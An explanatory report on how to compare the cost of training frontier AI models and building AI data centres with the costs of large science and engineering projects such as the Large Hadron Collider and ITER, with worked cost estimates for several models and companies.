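# The cost of training frontier AI compared with history's largest engineering projects

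## What is being compared, and in what units

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their day, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. Developers make them by training, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest such computations had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The sites that house the chips now cost tens of billions of dollars each, which places them among the largest engineering projects in history, such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator under the Franco-Swiss border; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France; the James Webb Space Telescope; and nuclear power stations. Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the American crash programmes that landed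 people on the Moon and built the first atomic bombs, are at the upper end of this range.

The costs of these projects are hard to put on one scale. People use "the cost of training" for at least three different sums, and for GPT-4 two of them differ by a factor of twenty. The cost of a collider is not much better defined, with credible estimates for the LHC ranging from $4 billion to $11 billion.

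### Three sums that pass for "the cost of training"

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. During pre-training, a program feeds the model pieces of data, mostly text, and the model predicts what comes next. The program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats the process an enormous number of times. Post-training then prepares the model for use, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. The final training run is the computation in both phases that directly produces the model a company releases.

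A run occupies equipment for some months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. When the run ended the chips were still there, ready for the next job. So a developer that owns its chips should charge the run only with the value they lost in the meantime, plus electricity. This is the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues let the value of a chip fall as fast as newer chips improve in price-performance (computing speed per dollar), which they take to be about 38 percent a year. A year-old chip is then worth 72 percent of what it cost, and for a run of a few months the sum works out as

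amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

Amortised costs depend heavily on the accounting convention used. If a hypothetical cluster cost $1 billion, a 100-day run starting on the day of delivery would use up about $88 million of that. The same run a year later would use up $64 million, because the hardware would already have lost value. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

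The final run is also only part of R&D compute, which is all the computing a developer buys for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the other uses as experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Final runs made up between 10 and 23 percent of the total at the three companies they examined.

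A cluster is the chips, networking, building and power supply at one site that can work together on one task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training. The same cluster may serve many final runs, thousands of experiments and a lot of customer traffic. Developers often rent clusters from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The developer then records the run as rent and the owner records the cluster as an asset, so adding the two counts the same chips twice.

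### What goes beside what

Each of these sums has a natural counterpart in an older project.

| AI cost | What the money buys | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Some months' use of a cluster, with electricity | One operating period of a machine |
| R&D compute in one year | All computing for research, experiments and training | Annual budget of a research programme |
| Cluster | A site full of equipment that will outlast the run | Construction of the machine itself |

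The usual mistake is to compare an AI figure from the top row with an engineering figure from the bottom row. CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), gives the collider's construction cost as 6.51 billion Swiss francs in *LHC Season 2 facts & figures* (2018). Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. A franc is worth roughly a dollar, so the collider seems to have cost about 160 times as much as the model. But the $40 million reflects the hardware value used up during the run, while the 6.51 billion francs is the cost of building a whole machine. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million, so the collider cost about eight times as much as that hardware.

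GPT-4's training run can also be compared with an operating run of the LHC. CERN allocated about 1.1 billion francs directly to the LHC for 2009 to 2012, the years of its first run. That covers only running costs, whereas the AI figure is mostly hardware depreciation, so a share of the collider's construction cost has to be added. Spread evenly over an assumed life of twenty years, construction adds 1.3 billion francs for those four years. The total of 2.4 billion francs is about sixty times the $40 million cost of GPT-4's run, though it covers four years of physics rather than a few months of computing.

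The opposite mistake, comparing a purchase that lasts for years with a single year's spending, makes AI look too big. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, estimated that the whole world spent roughly $3 billion a year on particle physics research. A computing cluster can cost tens of billions of dollars, but it is used for several years, so the fairer comparison is with a year's R&D compute, which was about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. That one company's spending is still larger than Shiltsev's estimate for an entire science. If anything, the comparison understates the AI side, because a research budget covers salaries and R&D compute does not. In the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs, salaries and equity made up between 29 and 49 percent of the full cost of development.

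Comparing the cluster with the collider by construction cost also leaves out how long each stays useful. The LHC sits in a tunnel that CERN dug for an earlier machine, and CERN ran it from 2008 until the summer of 2026, when it stopped for a major upgrade. AI chips lose most of their value in four or five years at the rate above. If the two cost the same to build, the cluster therefore costs much more per year, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips.

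### One machine, several prices

The LHC's published price varies with what its publisher chose to count. CERN's current web page, *The Large Hadron Collider*, lists 4.33 billion francs for materials alone, and the 6.51 billion above adds 2.18 billion for personnel. Neither total includes most of the cost of the detectors, the building-sized instruments that record the collisions, because separately funded collaborations of institutes paid for much of them. An older CERN page, *Cost comparisons*, converts 4.6 billion francs directly to 4 billion dollars. Shiltsev, who compared the costs of 17 accelerators on a common basis, estimated the LHC at 7 to 11 billion in 2014 dollars. Even that estimate is for a project that inherited its tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed it.

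Much of the spread comes from the use of two accounting methods. "European accounting" counts the industrial contracts for major items and the associated labour. "US accounting" counts all the project's costs, including research and development, engineering design, management, overheads, a contingency reserve, and escalation (expected price rises during construction). Shiltsev put the gap between the two at a factor of 2.0 to 2.5. The *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022), which costed proposed colliders, puts it at up to 2.0. Its example from outside accelerator physics is ITER, at 41 billion euros by the European method or 65 billion dollars by the US one, though part of that difference is due to the exchange rate.

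US accounting, which includes staff costs, is the better match for AI. The price of a chip covers the chipmaker's salaries, research and profit, so the price of a cluster bought on the open market includes most of those costs. Pricing a collider on contracts alone leaves out comparable staff costs, so they should be included in the total. If a project reports staff only in person-years, these have to be converted to money; the Snowmass task force used $200,000 per person-year.

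The total should also include in-kind contributions, which are finished components or whole buildings that a partner provides instead of cash. ITER's members make nine-tenths of their contributions this way. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* explains that this protects the partners from swings in exchange rates. It also leaves the project with no single bill, because each member pays its own manufacturers at its own wage levels and need not tell the others what it spent. ITER's *The world's largest Erector set* calculates a total by scaling up the European Union's estimate of its own share, as if all the manufacturing had taken place in Europe. The result is a sensible price for the reactor, but not the amount the members actually paid.

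The AI figures are also incomplete. Cottier and colleagues leave out the data-centre building and the interest on any loan, and the cluster prices from Pilz and colleagues cover only hardware. Anyone comparing these figures with the cost of a collider's civil engineering first has to add the cost of the building and the power supply.

Construction cost covers spending until the machine starts up. Life-cycle cost also includes design work and years of operation, and the difference matters far more for science projects than for clusters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so five years of operation add about an eighth to the up-front cost. Running the LHC for twenty years at the annual cost of its first run would add more than four-fifths to its construction cost. A cluster's purchase price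 is comparable to a project's construction cost, so if a project publishes only a life-cycle figure, its operating costs need to be subtracted.

Interest during construction stays out on both sides. Suppose a project spends $10 billion evenly over ten years, all of it borrowed at 7 percent. It opens with debts of about $14 billion. Spend the same money over two years and the debt is $10.7 billion. With interest in the total, a slow project looks like a bigger one, when the concrete and steel may be identical. (Slowness is a real cost to whoever is paying, and for nuclear power stations it is a large one, but it deserves a line to itself.)

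Comparing costs from different years requires constant dollars, the dollars of one stated year, because a dollar bought far more in 1965 than it does now. The year 2025 is a convenient choice because Pilz and colleagues price their clusters in 2025 dollars. For foreign projects, one can adjust for inflation in the home country and then convert to dollars, or convert first and then adjust for American inflation. The two methods give different answers because exchange rates do not move in line with prices. Adjusting for home inflation first is better, since most of the labor and concrete was bought at local prices.

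Here is the whole procedure for an invented accelerator in an invented country. The example puts all the spending in 2005 to keep the arithmetic short. A real project spreads its spending over many years, and each year's spending needs its own correction.

| Step | Working | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the published price | Includes loan interest; omits staff and a partner's magnets | 4.6 billion crowns |
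| Remove interest | 4.6 − 0.6 | 4.0 billion crowns |
| Add staff | 5,000 person-years at 100,000 crowns | 4.5 billion crowns |
| Add the magnets, at what they would have cost at home | 4.5 + 0.5 | 5.0 billion crowns |
| Correct for home inflation, 2005 to 2025 | Prices rose by 60 percent: 5.0 × 1.6 | 8.0 billion crowns |
| Change into dollars at the 2025 rate | 5 crowns to the dollar: 8.0 ÷ 5 | $1.6 billion |

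Simply dividing the published 4.6 billion crowns by today's exchange rate gives $0.92 billion, a little over half the proper figure. Converting to dollars before adjusting for inflation gives another answer. If the 2005 rate was 4 crowns to the dollar and American prices have since risen by half, the 5.0 billion crowns become $1.25 billion, or about $1.9 billion at today's prices. Because two defensible methods can differ this much, a 20 percent difference between an AI cluster and a foreign machine means little, though a factor of three is significant.

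### What counts as a bend

In several of these fields, the cost or size of the largest project grew for decades and then stopped growing at its earlier rate. The bend is the point where that happens. If successive record-holders cost $1, $2, $4 and $8 billion in constant dollars and the next two cost $10 and $12 billion, the bend is at $8 billion. The last two projects still set records, but by smaller margins than the one before them. If the next project cost $6 billion, that would be a fall, which can come many years after the bend or never. The series should include only machines that are finished or under construction, because a field that has stopped building can keep proposing larger ones. Shiltsev's list, for example, includes several colliders that physicists costed carefully but nobody built.

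Technical progress also changes how much a given sum buys. At the rate of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume for chips, a fixed budget buys five times as much computing after five years. Particle accelerators showed a somewhat similar trend while they were still growing. The Snowmass task force notes that their size and cost rose more slowly than their performance, thanks to new technology and industrial building methods. Shiltsev warns that even two colliders of equal length, energy, power and cost may differ in performance by an order of magnitude or more, depending on details such as beam quality.

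GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns. Anyone tracking only OpenAI's final runs could have wrongly concluded that summer that AI spending had bent. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A real bend should appear in clusters and R&D compute, where most of the money goes, and should last longer than the usual wait between records. That wait is about a year for clusters but can be decades for colliders, so physicists may not learn that their field has bent until long after it did.

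## What a training run costs, and what the research around it costs

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so nearly every figure is an outsider's estimate. Outsiders estimate how many chips ran for how many hours, then multiply the total chip-hours by a price per chip-hour. The number of chip-hours is usually the less certain input, because developers disclose so little about their runs. The price is easier to estimate, but it depends on whether the developer is treated as owning the chips or renting them.

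### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues assume that the developer owns its hardware, and they count the value the hardware loses during a training run as part of the run's cost. BLOOM, a language model trained in 2022 by a research collaboration called BigScience, is a convenient example because BigScience published its hardware use. The run took 1.16 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, or about 126 days on 384 chips.

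An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, but to train anything it must be installed in a server with ordinary processors, memory and fast links to the neighbouring chips. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of a complete Nvidia server with the price of the eight chips inside it and found that the server raised the cost per A100 by a factor of 1.66. Networking between servers accounts for about 19 percent of a cluster's total hardware cost, which raises the cost per chip by another factor of 1.23 (100 divided by 81).

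By the time BLOOM's run began, buyers had been able to get A100s for about 1.6 years. The yearly improvement of 38 percent mentioned earlier is 0.14 orders of magnitude, so the effect of age is:

value per chip at the start = installed cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The earlier formula for amortised cost then applies, with chip-hours divided by 8,760 (the hours in a year) replacing the number of chips and the length of the run. Its factor of 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the cost of long runs. For a full-year run, it gives 32 percent of the hardware's value instead of the exact 28 percent, but few runs last that long.

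Chip-hours are a practical unit because outsiders, who often don't know the number of chips or the length of the run, can still estimate them if they know the size of the model and the amount of training data. They estimate the total number of arithmetic operations (roughly six per parameter for each piece of text) and divide it by the speed at which such chips run in practice.

The last component is the cost of electricity, which is the product of five factors: the chip-hours, the power rating of a chip and its share of the server, the average fraction of that rating the equipment draws, an overhead factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. For Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues put the average draw at 75 percent of the rating. The overhead factor is 1.1 in the data centres of the largest technology companies and 1.25 elsewhere.

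| Step for BLOOM | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 | Sale price in 2020 | $15,000 |
| Add its share of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
| Add networking between servers | × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Allow for 1.6 years of ageing | ÷ 1.67 | $18,300 |
| Hardware cost per chip-hour | × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 | $0.67 |
| Hardware cost of the run | × 1.16 million chip-hours | $0.78 million |
| Add electricity | 0.87 million kWh at 8 cents | $0.85 million |

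The electricity line assumes a rating of 0.8 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and colleagues estimate BLOOM's cost at $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another, so this simplified estimate is close to theirs. Across their full set of models, chips account for 44 percent of the cost on average, the rest of the server for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and electricity for 9 percent.

### Why rented chips look more expensive

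The other way to price a chip-hour is to look up what a cloud company charges for one. Multiplying that price by the number of chip-hours gives about $2 million for BLOOM, more than twice the owner's figure. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that rental estimates are around twice as high as ownership estimates on average.

A cloud company's hourly price covers the building, staff, repairs, loan interest and the hours when nobody rents the chip, plus a profit. Some of the gap between the two estimates is therefore profit that an owner doesn't pay. The rest includes building and interest costs, which an owner does pay but the lower estimate, based on depreciation, leaves out. List prices are also a poor guide to what big customers pay. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable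 and could fall well below the list. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for developers who may have committed to less.

They could check their estimates against actual costs for only two models. BLOOM's whole project cost about 3 million (dollars or euros, depending on the source), and the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. That falls between their rental and depreciation estimates, nearer the lower one. The other model was OPT-175B, Meta's replication of OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's engineers recorded in their logbook that the cluster cost $2,500 an hour, and the run took 793.5 hours, for a total of $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the depreciation estimate $0.7 million. These two cases suggest that the depreciation method gives estimates that are too low, but the evidence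 is thin, and both models were far below the scale of GPT-4.

The estimates of $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's model from late 2023, are very uncertain. For models trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4 may have cost between $12 million and $160 million. Gemini Ultra's cost is harder to estimate because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, which it did not sell at the time. The researchers estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and had a market value of about $12,100, and they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. This low chip price helps explain why Gemini Ultra looks cheaper than GPT-4, even though its cluster needed about 35 megawatts of power, more than any other in the study.

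These were the most expensive publicly announced runs when the paper came out, but a frontier run now costs at least ten times as much.

### Grok 4, priced twice

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for 102 days. Epoch based this estimate on what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far the company had scaled up since.

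Epoch AI estimated the rental cost at $467 million to $541 million, with a median of $490 million, assuming a price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour.

Epoch AI's ownership calculation adds the cost of electricity to depreciation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training rarely draw their maximum. The result is nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 310 gigawatt-hours for the run, which cost between $25 million and $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. For depreciation, Epoch AI used the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long a purchased chip keeps its value, then charged the run for its share of that period. The median total was again $490 million.

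The exact agreement between the two methods is weak confirmation because both depend most heavily on the same estimate of chip-hours. Both would give $245 million if xAI used half as many chip-hours, and $980 million if it used twice as many. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the chip-hours are significantly uncertain. The match does suggest that the choice between owning and renting chips made less difference by 2025 than it had for BLOOM. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, hardly more than Epoch AI's estimate of an owner's hourly cost for depreciation and electricity.

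### GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI had better evidence about its hardware than about its computation. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and combined the ranges of chips and days given earlier with a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of roughly $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion, but all three inputs would have to be at the same extreme to produce either figure. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at roughly the same level as Grok 4, but slightly lower.

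OpenAI's next flagship probably cost less, even though the company had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found ways to make post-training useful at a much larger scale, by training "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. The new methods could also cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance.

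In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, though doing so would presumably have produced something better yet. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a lack of time. Post-training at that scale needs a lot of specially made training material and many experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, although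 Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

The argument also implied that the dip would be brief. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, fast enough to soon match pre-training compute. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly triple the entire budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

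### What is known about a 2026 run

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. In an interview covered by PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips.

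Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a cost, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at $500 million to $1 billion, which seems to be the only public estimate. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $540 million, and running them for 120 days at $3.50 would cost about $1 billion. The number of chips is well supported, but Infobae gives no source for the length of the run, and 60 or 200 days would be just as compatible with what Huang and Brockman said.

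If the estimate is roughly right, Astra took about as many chip-hours as Grok 4 (216 to 288 million) but on much faster chips. That would fit Epoch AI's prediction about computing, though the cost would have risen much less. Comparable estimates for Anthropic's and Google's 2026 models do not seem to be public.

### How fast the cost grows

The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year comes from 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. The 90 percent range is 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices give almost the same growth, 2.5-fold, because doubling every estimate does not change the slope. The choice of models matters more. Leaving out those trained on Google's chips, whose costs are the least certain, raises the rate to about 3.0. Costs also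 vary widely around the line, and release date accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, that rate multiplies the cost by 150, compared with 33 for 2.4-fold annual growth.

The higher figure follows almost directly from two other trends on the same page. Computing for the training of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. A developer that needs five times as much computing, and gets 1.49 times as much for each dollar, has to spend 5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4 times as much money. In general,

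growth in cost ≈ growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

The relation is approximate and can be well off over short periods. Epoch AI notes that price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. With computing growing fivefold a year, costs would have risen fivefold in a year when price-performance stayed flat and 2.5-fold in a year when it doubled.

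The relation also assumes that developers keep their chips equally busy. In their estimates for two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical speed in pre-training. They assume a much lower percentage for the reinforcement learning that dominates modern post-training, where the model must generate long answers before anyone can score them. As post-training takes up more of the run, the average useful operation costs more, and the cost of a run can grow faster than the formula predicts.

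It is less clear whether 3.5 describes recent runs. The table compares the individual estimates. The rental figure for GPT-4 is simply the depreciation figure doubled to match the average gap between the methods.

| Model | Released | Depreciation method | Rental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | about $80 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no estimate | about $390 million |
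| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | $490 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no estimate | $500 million to $1 billion |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of training grew about 2.9-fold a year by the depreciation method and 2.2-fold by the rental method. From GPT-4 to Astra, it grew between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold a year at rental prices. All of these rates are below 3.5-fold a year. If the cost had grown 3.5-fold a year after Grok 4, a record run in September 2026 would have cost about $2.1 billion, at least twice the press estimate for Astra.

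Four models are weak evidence of a trend, and the series starts from GPT-4, which was unusually expensive for its day. No other publicly announced run had passed it by the end of 2023, though a larger run may have gone unreported. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year. The largest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used well over three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

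Industry forecasts also exceeded the estimates. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, probably cost less than half that. For the most expensive runs since GPT-4, cost growth of two- to threefold a year fits the available estimates better than 3.5-fold, and the older figure of 2.4 still looks fairly accurate.

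### The research around the run

To account for the experiments around a final run, Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence came from older models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 had added at least 14 percent to the computing for the main one, and Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. At the median, a $40 million final run for GPT-4 implies about $90 million in hardware costs over the whole of development.

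The ratio at OpenAI in 2024 was closer to ten. Documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which journalists later saw, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for the year and $5 billion of R&D compute in all. The final training runs of the resulting models, of which GPT-4.5 was by far the largest, cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of R&D compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead, R&D compute would be $7 billion and the share about 7 percent. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year, so these figures are less certain than audited ones.

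Some of the jump from two to ten comes from different definitions. Cottier and colleagues counted the experiments behind one model, while the OpenAI figure covers everything the company tried in a year, including ideas that didn't work and models it never released.

Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations:

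cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The type of chip these companies used can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Companies pay for research some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in a window three months later.

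Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because its disclosed spending covers only the computing it bought from others, and it also has some hardware of its own.

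One would expect the final run to make up a larger share of total cost at companies behind the frontier. They can skip many failed experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on the output of the leaders' models, or just being encouraged by knowing that something works. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show which is the exception. If this explanation is right, the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of entry for a company that still has to find out what to build. The final run may be only a tenth of that company's total cost, though it is most of the total for a company that already knows.

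### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend in a year

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's spending from leaks. Epoch AI, for example, based its breakdown of the company's 2025 costs on internal projections reported by The Information. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US market regulator for its initial public offering. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion for the same months in 2025.

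That sum covers everything, including the chips used to answer customers' questions. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. The usual figure for research comes from subtraction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts two amounts from the total: the cost Anthropic reported for serving customers, and the most that free use of its Claude models could have cost.

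| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filed |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filed |
| Free access to Claude | at most 0.12 | at most 0.64 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 1.20 | at least 5.93 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

The $5.93 billion is therefore an outside estimate built on filed numbers. It is somewhat broader than R&D compute because it includes Anthropic staff using Claude in their daily work. Nobody outside the company can say how much of it went to final training runs. If the share was similar to OpenAI's in 2024, those runs would have cost around $600 million in those six months, but nothing in the filing confirms this.

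A week later Anthropic added results for the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter, more than in the first half. Higher prices account for some of this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at rates well above those in its long-term contracts.

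Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are less certain. Epoch AI infers from 2024 investor documents that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That share is only a rough guide to computing costs, because some of it may have paid for other things and OpenAI had other suppliers. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion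 on computing, according to Epoch AI. Growth from $7 billion to $50 billion in two years is about 2.7-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's threefold.

So both companies' compute spending has been growing at least as fast as the cost of the largest runs, and probably faster. If the press estimate is right, Astra's final run cost 1 to 2 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Even if half of that spending went to serving customers, the run would be only 2 to 4 percent of the rest.

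## What a training cluster costs

A final training run accounts for only a small share of a developer's spending on computing, but it needs a very large cluster, and somebody has to pay for the whole cluster before it does any work. In an estimate published in May 2026, Epoch AI put the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud services, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor.

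### Inside a one-gigawatt site

The estimate assumes a hypothetical site filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, servers and networking account for $26 billion of the up-front cost, and the building, land and grid connection for the other $12 billion.

The cost of the servers alone can be calculated from the total cost of ownership, which is the operating cost plus the purchase price spread over the years of use. Epoch AI puts this total at $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60 percent of it, or $5.1 billion. The model counts 24 percent of the servers' purchase price as a cost each year, so the servers must cost about $21 billion to buy. That leaves about $5 billion for the network.

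Electricity makes up most of the operating cost. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion a year

Maintenance, staff, taxes and water account for most of the rest.

The estimate includes substations but no power plants. Some developers install their own gas turbines because they can't get a grid connection soon enough, and they would have to add the price of the turbines. Epoch AI also assumes no sales tax, because most American states exempt data-centre equipment. Its figures for property tax breaks are uncertain because many of the agreements are incomplete or hard to compare.

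The cost per gigawatt also depends on which equipment the gigawatt covers. The $38 billion figure is for a gigawatt of IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and power conversion raise the site's peak demand by another 20 to 40 percent, so a gigawatt of total facility power costs only about $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an older figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the other IT equipment. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so the older figure converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the apparent fall in price seems to be just a change of unit.

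### Why other estimates differ

The research firm Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is $5.9 million per rack, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Bernstein's total is close to Epoch AI's, but its split is different, with about $20 billion per gigawatt for hardware and $15 billion for everything else.

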